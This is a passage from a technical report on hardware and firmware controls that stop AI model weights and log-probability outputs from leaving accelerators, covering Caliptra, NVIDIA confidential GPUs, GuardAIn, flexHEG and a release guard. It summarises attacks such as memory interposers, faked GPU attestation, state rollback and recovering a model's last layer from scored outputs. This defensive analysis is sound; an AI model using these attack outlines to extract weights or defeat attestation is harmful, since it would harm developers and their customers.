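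Caliptra can also update its firmware without restarting the chip, which creates a different problem. If a chip goes from version 3 to 4 to 5 while running, its current measurement is that of version 5, but version 4 may have done damage in the meantime. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative record as well:

new record = hash(old record, new measurement)

A verifier can replay a log of the updates and check that it produces the same record. Version 4 can't erase its own entry, which remains until the chip's next cold restart.

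These firmware protections don't protect the bank's quota of 100 log-probability responses. If one of the bank's administrators restores a file saved when the count was 20, firmware version 5 starts normally, passes every check and reads the count as 20. The chip prevents firmware rollback, but preventing this kind of state rollback requires a separate usage counter. The version fuses can't serve as that counter because their 64 steps are too few to count even one customer's 100 responses.

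NVIDIA's GPUs have their own root of trust. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that nothing can modify the firmware between loading and the next reset. The paper lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode is meant to resist, but doesn't describe a version counter like Caliptra's.

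Remote attestation gives a developer another way to reject old versions. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, a firmware or driver update changes the attestation evidence, so operators must update the approved values before any production keys are released. The developer must also remove the old values, as with a retired VM image. The GPU can still run version 4 for anyone who doesn't check the evidence.

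### The ways out of an accelerator

Data could leave a GPU through several connections. The table lists them with the protections that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for NVIDIA's confidential mode. The last column adds what the driver or host still controls.

| Path | What confidential mode does | What remains with the driver or host |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the host can see | Puts only encrypted data there | The driver has the key and chooses what to fetch |
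| Direct memory access (DMA) | Encrypts transfers and limits them to shared pages | The driver orders the transfers |
| PCIe, the connection to the main processor | Encrypts traffic and rejects altered or repeated messages | The host can observe sizes and timing |
| NVLink, the connection between GPUs | Encrypts traffic on Blackwell but not on Hopper | On Hopper, the operator has to keep people from probing the links |
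| JTAG, a debugging port | Disables it | The operator chooses the GPU's mode, so a verifier has to check it |
| Performance counters, used for diagnostics | Disables them, except in a special developer mode | A verifier has to reject the developer mode |
| Telemetry through the server's management controller | Reduces it to anonymous data about the card's health | The operator can still read the health data |

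The PCIe encryption avoids the weakness that the interposer attacks exploited in memory encryption, because both ends count messages and use the count to vary the encryption of each one.

The weak point is the main processor's end of the connection. According to NVIDIA, the driver runs there, inside the confidential VM, and shares the session key with the GPU. An attacker who can read the VM's memory with an interposer might find that key and decrypt the recorded traffic. Changing the key often would limit how much traffic each key could decrypt, but NVIDIA said in its B200 release notes that it did not yet support this when a VM uses a single GPU.

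A large model's data constantly moves between GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of Hopper's multi-GPU mode to improve performance. Instead, one VM gets all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers the switches too. This keeps other customers off the links but doesn't protect the data from someone with a physical probe. On servers with eight B200 or B300 GPUs, NVIDIA encrypts the links.

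Most of the protections in the table rely on the attacker being outside the confidential VM. An attacker who has compromised the serving software inside the VM can still request log-probabilities through the driver, and the GPU will return them because the VM is authorized to receive them.

### Establishing which GPU the VM is using

A verifier must also confirm that the GPU in the attestation report is the one running the workload. In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a GPU in another computer. The host normally assigns devices to VMs, and it may be malicious.

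The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a framework for bringing a PCIe device into a VM's protected environment. Once the VM and the GPU have established trust, the GPU can exchange data with the VM directly, without the encrypted staging area. A companion technology, IDE, encrypts the connection and detects changes to the traffic. The processor and the GPU must both support TDISP, and any switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described TDISP as a future alternative for Blackwell systems.

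A trustworthy report on device assignment must include evidence from the processor that identifies the VM, and evidence from the GPU that identifies it, its firmware and its mode. It must also include signed evidence tying that GPU to that VM, or an attacker can combine genuine reports from different machines. For egress control, the report should also cover the settings in the table, such as whether the debugging port is off and whether the links between GPUs are encrypted.

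*Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for GPU, AI Accelerator, DPU, SmartNIC, and Confidential-Computing Infrastructure* (Das, 2026) describes how composite attestation can combine evidence from a VM, a GPU and a network card. Das cautions that the result establishes nothing about properties that nobody measured, claimed or assessed. Composite attestation would also fail against an attacker with a stolen processor key, who could sign a false statement about which GPU the VM was using.

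### GuardAIn: trusting only the accelerator

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the main processor's TEE, and therefore on the memory encryption that the interposers defeated. GuardAIn, which Dhar and colleagues built at Huawei's Zurich research centre, treats the whole host as hostile. The developer and the customer each agree a key directly with the accelerator. The host handles only encrypted weights, prompts and answers, so an interposer on its memory would record only encrypted data.

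They built a prototype by changing the firmware and supporting software of the Ascend 910A, with about 2,000 lines of code and no new hardware. A request goes through these steps:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and prompt into the accelerator's memory and gives the command to run.
2. The firmware removes the host's access to that memory.
3. It checks that the list of tasks is the one the developer and the customer approved.
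4. It decrypts the model and prompt, and the accelerator computes the answer.
5. The firmware encrypts the answer with the customer's key, and only then lets the host collect it.

The firmware waits for confirmation that the memory is locked before it decrypts the weights. If it decrypted them before step 2, the host could copy them.

The host might also try to steal the weights through the output. It could add a task that copies them there, which step 3 is meant to catch. It could also give the weights' address as the location for the output, so the firmware rejects any output area that overlaps memory already in use. The firmware also blocks debugging commands.

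Most of the costs are small.

| Workload | Added time |
|---|---|
| Answering with Llama3-ChatQA (8 billion parameters), prompt of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Answering with GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), prompt of 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Answering with GPT-Neo, prompt of 50 tokens | 16% |
| Training NanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50% to 71%, or about 0.17 seconds |

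The percentage falls as models and prompts grow, because computation grows faster than encryption. Locking and unlocking memory in 4 KB pieces took about seven seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, but each 1 GB piece takes only about 15 microseconds.

These results don't carry over to the largest models, because the prototype protects one customer's work on one accelerator. Running a model on several chips would require encrypting the data that passes between them. The links between Ascend 910A chips carry 480 gigabits per second (60 GB/s), while GuardAIn's software encrypts at most about 6 GB/s. Dhar and colleagues say encrypting this traffic would need dedicated hardware. The host can also see the model's architecture, so a thief would not have to infer it.

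GuardAIn handles firmware downgrades differently from Caliptra. A hostile cloud company can install an older version, but the accelerator includes its firmware measurement in the key exchange, so the developer and the customer can detect the old version and withhold their data.

GuardAIn has a more basic limitation as an egress control. The output it encrypts for the customer is the full list of next-token scores, which is the privileged output a developer may want to ration. A customer who collected enough of these lists could recover the model's last layer with the algebra that worked on OpenAI's models. Dhar and colleagues consider theft through queries out of scope, but suggest that a developer could add a task that rejects requests after a given number. Step 3 would then stop the host from removing that task.

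That comes close to a release gate on the accelerator. But the host can end the session or reset the chip, and either would reset a count in the accelerator's ordinary memory to zero. The developer would also want the chip to choose each token itself and send out only that token, unless the customer had permission to see the scores.

### A gate on the network card

A SmartNIC is a network card with its own processor, and a data processing unit (DPU) is a similar device that takes over more of the server's work. Either can run a check outside the host's operating system. Das proposes such a device as a possible place for the release gate, just before data enters the network.

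The developer wouldn't have to change the model or the accelerator. The card could restrict destinations, cap the volume of outgoing data or require a valid permission for each privileged response. It wouldn't need to check a permission for every packet, since Das calls for the check only where an action takes effect. His main examples are AI agents' actions, such as making a payment or deleting a database, but the same check could apply to log-probabilities.

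An intruder who controls the host's operating system would then still have to get past the card. A firewall on the host wouldn't provide this protection, but a separate gateway would provide much the same. However, if the confidential VM encrypts a response for the customer, the card can't read it and has to rely on a label from software inside the VM, which an intruder there can falsify.

Like a gateway, the card doesn't control other exits, such as a management controller with its own network connection. In the bank example, the bank's staff would probably administer the card too, so the developer would need attestation of its firmware and settings. Caliptra's scope includes SmartNICs, so their makers could protect that firmware the same way as a GPU's. But Das's design is a proposal, not a product, and he says that naming NVIDIA and Intel technology in it doesn't imply that either company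 endorses it.

### Protected firmware without permissions

The fourth tier requires firmware to check for permission before each release. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe signed firmware, isolation, encryption and attestation for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, but no permission check for individual releases. The GPU encrypts whatever the driver asks it to send, without checking which customer will receive it or how much that customer has already received. Signed firmware is therefore not enough to place NVIDIA's confidential GPUs in the fourth tier, though this conclusion doesn't extend to other makers' accelerators.

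Caliptra leaves the same gap. It provides services for starting and identifying a chip, but CHIPS Alliance doesn't require it to handle the data the chip processes. A GPU could implement Caliptra perfectly, refuse to load firmware version 4, and still send log-probabilities to anyone who controls the driver.

A signature, a measurement and a minimum version are evidence that the firmware is protected, but not that it controls egress. To show that it controls egress, a vendor would have to show that the firmware checks a permission on every path in the table, and that restoring old data can't make a used permission valid again.

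An AI developer would have to persuade NVIDIA to add such a check to its GPUs, because they accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GuardAIn team could change the Ascend's firmware because most of its members worked for the chip's maker.

### When one company signs everything

Signed firmware concentrates trust in the company that signs it. If a government compelled an accelerator vendor to add a backdoor, or a thief stole the vendor's signing key, the malicious firmware would have a valid signature and could carry a higher version number than the legitimate firmware. It could then raise the minimum version the accelerator accepts, and downgrade protection would prevent owners from returning to the legitimate firmware. If the firmware is closed-source, outsiders also can't read the code that an approved measurement represents.

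Open designs partly address this objection. Caliptra's circuit design and firmware are public, so anyone can look for backdoors. If the owner has burned the hash of its own key into the fuses, Caliptra rejects any firmware not signed with that key, so the vendor can't force an update. The chip can also revoke a stolen vendor key.

The owner's signature helps the company that owns the machine, which may not be the company that needs protection. In the bank's server room, the bank would hold the owner's key and could refuse a suspicious update from the chipmaker. The AI developer could not block the update and could only withhold the weights after checking the attestation report.

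An open root of trust also covers only a small part of the chip, and the firmware that schedules work and moves data on the accelerator can remain closed. A published design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to match it, and CHIPS Alliance leaves chip integration and security during manufacturing outside its specification. A developer using an accelerator with Caliptra can inspect the code that approves the firmware, but it still has to trust the vendor for the firmware that handles the weights.

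## Dedicated silicon: the flexHEG design and hardware release guards

With signed firmware, the vendor still controls the code that moves data off an accelerator. Dedicated silicon, the fifth tier, puts a separate circuit between the accelerator and the outside, so the check no longer depends on the accelerator's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe one such design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA.

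Petrie and Aarne concentrate on treaties and regulation, but they also list protecting model weights from theft among flexHEG's uses. Under a treaty, a developer might use flexHEG to prove that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without showing an inspector its code. A release gate does a different job but could use much of the same hardware.

### Guarantee Processor, Secure Enclosure and Interlock

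The Guarantee Processor is a small computer attached to the accelerator. It checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. In stricter versions it can also stop the accelerator. It should be simple enough for its designers to publish in full, so that outsiders can compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. It still needs about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, because it has to recompute samples of the accelerator's results.

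The Secure Enclosure is a physical shell around the processor and one or more accelerators. It should keep out probes, including the interposers that defeated memory encryption.

The Interlock is a component on the accelerator's main data path. Data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through it, and it can encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The Interlock handles the data itself, whereas a processor that only monitors from the side may receive false readings. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so nobody has to trust the accelerator's internal design.

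The Interlock has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate the encryption work for Nvidia's H100 as a share of what the chip can compute:

share = bandwidth × 75 operations per byte / (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the main processor and wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
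| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

An Interlock close to the chip leaves an attacker fewer places to tap unencrypted data but has to process far more of it.

Encryption also lets the Guarantee Processors control which machines receive data. Before a job starts, the operator declares which machines will communicate. Each processor can then request permission to send data to those machines from an outside authority, which can set time or bandwidth limits. The processor encrypts its session key only for the approved machines, so other machines can't read the traffic if they intercept it.

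### What a release gate could reuse

If the developer acted as the outside authority, flexHEG would already control destinations. The specification also calls for secure boot with protection against firmware rollback, and for secure permanent memory that can detect changes to less trusted storage. Keeping a usage count in that memory would protect it from state rollback too.

FlexHEG can require signatures from several parties before it accepts new code, which would be useful in the bank's server room. If the developer and the bank both had to sign, neither could change the gate alone, though either could block an urgent repair. The design can also make an accelerator stop unless it regularly receives a new licence. A developer could therefore cut off a customer whose model is already running by withholding the licence, whereas disabling a key in NVIDIA's architecture doesn't stop a running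 model.

FlexHEG would need different rules to work as a release gate. Its example rules concern quantities such as total computation and the number of linked chips, while a release gate's rules would depend on the requester, the output type, the destination and the remaining allowance. For the bank's 100th log-probability response, the processor would record the 100th unit as used, check the permission, encrypt the response for its recipient and only then send it. It would also have to identify log-probabilities without relying on a label from the host.

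The best position for the Interlock may also differ. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which outside engineers could replace without redesigning the accelerator. In the Nvidia racks they describe, one network connects accelerators in different racks, and a separate one connects to the internet and to storage for saved weights. The first network is more informative for measuring a training run, but answers and weight files leave through the second, so a release gate would have to guard that one too.

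Some versions of the Guarantee Processor monitor the accelerator by reading its memory directly, so anyone who took over such a processor could read the weights. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading memory this way, and a developer would have to relax that protection to install the processor.

### Keeping the enclosure closed

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect an intrusion as it happens, for example by measuring the resistance of a fine mesh in the walls or the way radio waves travel inside. The enclosure can then erase its keys or destroy the chip, for example with a stored electrical charge. A battery keeps the sensors working if an attacker cuts the power.

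A third method derives a key from the physical properties of the mesh. Damage to the mesh changes the key, so the device can no longer decrypt its data. The method needs no battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop a quick attack.

Tamper evidence may be enough to verify a treaty, because a government would have to modify many accelerators to gain much. But Petrie and Aarne recognise that a thief who wants the weights may need to open only one. A developer protecting weights therefore needs an enclosure that erases the keys before a thief can extract them.

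Enclosure designs also have to account for heat and repairs. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air, liquid or heat has to pass through the wall. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians can't easily repair a machine that destroys itself when they open it. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so it can keep working after a few failures.

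IBM and Private Machines sell security processors with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. In April 2025 there were four such devices, and none had been publicly broken, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. These four devices do not contain AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

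### Four ways to add the guarantees

Petrie and Aarne compare building flexHEG into new accelerators, fitting it to existing ones, changing the firmware, and relying on software in a TEE. They don't price the options, so the cost column describes what each one requires.

| Option | Security | Main cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | Best, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter | A new chip design and close cooperation from its maker | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier |
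| Retrofitted hardware | Easier to detach, so it depends more on the enclosure | Extra components and a more closely guarded supply chain | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Firmware | Depends on secure boot, which a well-timed voltage disturbance can defeat on some chips | The maker has to write or sign the update | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| Software in a TEE | Weakest against someone with physical access | No new hardware | Soonest; no figure given |

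The software option can provide evidence of what ran, but it can't stop the owner from running something else on the same machine. This matters less for a release gate, because a developer can withhold the weights from any machine that isn't running the approved software.

Changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that began in October 2026 would complete both stages between mid-2030 and late 2034. A treaty has to wait for both, since a party that cheated could use older chips. A developer that only wants to protect its own model could start once it had enough new accelerators to run the model, provided it kept the weights off the old ones.

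Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for a version based on the network card. They estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years and that an open Guarantee Processor design would take 10 to 40. Much of the remaining work concerns checking descriptions of AI computations, and a release gate could mostly omit that work.

### A release guard beside the GPU's cache

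The accelerator that Xue and colleagues propose for function secret sharing has a "release guard" that is much closer to Das's gate and controls the output of the protected module. The guard is a state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a fixed list of states and can move between them only in permitted ways. Its enabling signals come from protected checking circuits and a protected ledger, not from memory the host can write to, so a hostile driver can't open the guard by writing "approved" to that memory.

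The ledger moves each operation through the following states.

| State | What the module has done |
|---|---|
| NEW | Nothing yet |
| RESERVED | Marked the operation's secret random numbers as used, before issuing any material based on them |
| PREPARED | Given the host the material it needs, once only |
| FROZEN | Copied the host's result into protected storage |
| VERIFIED | Checked the frozen copy together with the module in the other server |
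| CONSUMED | Used the verified result, which nobody can now use again |
| RELEASED | Sent the output with a certificate for its recipient and content |

If a check fails or a step occurs out of order, the operation moves to an eighth state, ABORTED. The module then blocks every outstanding output from the same security epoch.

The copy in the FROZEN state prevents a host from submitting a correct result, waiting for the check to succeed and then swapping in a different one, because the module checks the frozen copy and uses that same copy afterwards. The module also chooses the random numbers for the check only after freezing the result, so the host can't design an error that would pass with those numbers.

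Each value has three authentication tags, made with separate secret keys. With p = 2^61 − 1, the chance that a batch containing a wrong value passes all three checks is at most

(2/p)^3 ≈ 2^−180

Over four billion batches, the total chance is still only about 2^−148.

The guard covers only the module's own output, yet the GPU, its driver and its memory remain outside the protected area. Xue and colleagues can allow this because each server holds only one part of every secret value:

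x = x₀ + x₁ (modulo p)

Either part alone looks like a random number, so a debugger attached to one GPU reveals nothing useful about x. Someone who controls both servers can add the parts to recover x, and the security proof does not cover that case. If the bank ran both servers in its own building, it could recover the values the guard was supposed to hold back.

### What Xue and colleagues built and measured

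Xue and colleagues describe three test versions. The first runs the GPU calculations on a real Nvidia A100 and imitates the protected module in software. The second puts a reduced design on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, with 16 encryption engines instead of 64. The third simulates a module built into the GPU, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished A100. The main performance results come from this simulation.

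| Running BERT-Base, a small language model, over a local network | Time |
|---|---|
| Earlier accelerator, which assumes that both servers follow the rules | 1.42 s |
| New design, which tolerates one hostile server | 3.83 s |
| Comparable method without the protected modules, using keys from an outside supplier | 43.9 s |

Most of the 43.9 seconds goes into delivering 37.6 GB of keys and related data for each query. Excluding delivery time, the new design is only 1.6 times as fast. Even 3.83 seconds is slow for a model of this size, so the design is far from able to run a frontier model.

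The guard itself adds little overhead. The new protections would take up 0.145 square millimetres and use about half a watt on a 7-nanometre chip. Checking results takes 2.8 milliseconds of the module's time per query, but most of the added delay comes from the GPU's extra arithmetic on authentication tags. A release guard in an ordinary AI service, without secret sharing, would avoid that arithmetic but would need another way to protect the GPU's other exits.

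The software reference model passes its 22 tests, and Xue and colleagues report results from six deliberately introduced faults, including one against the guard. But the paper is inconsistent about the hardware tests. According to its introduction, the GPU tests have run, but according to a later section, the GPU test needed to set an important overhead estimate has not. If the arithmetic is twice as slow as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, rather than 1.25 times as slow, the 3.83 seconds become 5.39.

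The security proof assumes that the module's code and circuits are correct and that nobody attacks them physically. The design also has no customer quotas. The ledger prevents the same operation from being used twice, but a limit of 100 responses would need a count that survives a restart.

### Guarding every wire

Silicon can support the strongest claim about alternate egress because an accelerator has a fixed number of wires, whereas a programmer can open a new network connection with one line of code. If every wire out of the enclosure passes through the guard, a compromised host, driver or accelerator can't send data around it. The debugging log that bypasses Das's Python gate would have to pass through this guard.

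The claim depends on a complete inventory of connections. For the Nvidia racks that Petrie and Aarne describe, this would include the links between GPUs, both data networks, the management network and the slots for storage drives. Enclosing a whole rack makes the GPU links internal, which shortens the inventory. Power cables and cooling pipes also cross the enclosure wall, and an attacker might signal through changes in power use, which a guard on the data wires would not stop.

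Engineers need debugging ports to test a new chip, but a port that still works after delivery lets data bypass the guard. Permanently disabling the port prevents this, though it makes later faults harder to diagnose.

The logic must also be correct. A small state machine is much easier to examine than a GPU driver, but an error in it affects every device.

Buyers also have to trust the manufacturer. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, which leaves the layout intact and is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three Guarantee Processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Requiring all three to agree would be safer for a release gate because one uncompromised processor could then stop a leak, although one faulty or compromised processor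 could also stop the service.

Finally, the enclosure must keep attackers from attaching a probe between the accelerator and the guard. A probe there would bypass the guard, so the inventory of outside wires would not help.

### Repairs and ageing cryptography

The owner can update a Guarantee Processor's software, but a mistake in a fixed circuit may last as long as the chip. Moving more of the gate into software makes repairs easier but also gives an attacker more to change. Petrie and Aarne also discuss a minimum set of rules that no later update could revoke. These rules would reassure customers, but nobody could fix a flaw in them without the users' cooperation.

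Cryptography also becomes outdated. Ansari notes that when experts withdraw an encryption method built into a TEE's hardware, owners may have to replace the hardware. The same would apply to a guard with fixed encryption circuits. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne want signatures that could resist future quantum computers. The Interlock also has to keep up with faster accelerators, so each new generation of accelerators may need a new version of it.

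### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI with hardware, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". FlexHEG's verifiable claims, on-chip counting of computation and built-in off-switches were all rated "requires R&D", meaning they were plausible but had no working prototypes. Physical inspection was the only verification method rated fully deployable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

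Ansari raises two engineering objections to flexHEG. First, a single Guarantee Processor is easier to protect than many scattered circuits, but it is also a single point of failure. Second, nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic goes through that processor. The estimates of encryption work leave out delays and rule checking, so they don't measure this loss.

Ansari argues that even a state can't economically probe thousands of chips one by one, which again helps a treaty more than it protects weights. Ansari worries more that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, a risk that applies equally to treaties and weights. None of the 20 mechanisms is a release gate, so the ratings describe the underlying hardware, not a finished egress control.

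| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| FlexHEG with an Interlock and tamper-responsive enclosure | Proposed |
| FlexHEG device that measures power use | Prototyped by April 2025; it does not control the data path |
| Release guard from Xue and colleagues | Software model, reduced FPGA design and simulation, 2026 |
| Network cards with built-in encryption, at up to 800 Gbit/s | Shipping |
| Tamper-responsive security processors | Shipping, but without AI accelerators |

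The shipping products supply useful parts, but none of them checks a permission before a model's output leaves.

### Trusted chips or external devices

Some researchers doubt that anyone should wait for such chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device so that rival governments would not need a processor they both trust. It sits at the edge of a data centre, so it works with existing accelerators.

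An external device doesn't require years of chip design, and it requires much less trust in the factory that makes the accelerator. It still depends on security guards and inspectors to stop data from leaving the building by another route. It also can inspect only what reaches the boundary, where outgoing data may already be encrypted and an answer may contain hidden pieces of the weights. A hardware guard inside the accelerator's enclosure could inspect outputs before encryption and stop log-probabilities from reaching a host computer that somebody else controls.

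The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests. Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclosure could be as large as an entire data centre, so a device at the building's edge would function as an Interlock. Xue and colleagues also modelled their module as a separate card connected to the GPU, which increased the time for BERT-Base only from 3.83 to 3.87 seconds. However, their GPU handles only one part of each secret, so moving the guard outside does not expose the values as it would in an ordinary AI service.

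The choice depends mainly on who controls the building. A developer with its own guarded data centre can put an external device at the edge now and replace it when a better one appears. It can't do this in the bank's server room, because the bank's staff control the walls, the cables and the people who inspect them. The protected boundary there has to be around the accelerator itself, and the developer needs a chip and an enclosure that it can trust even when the bank owns them.
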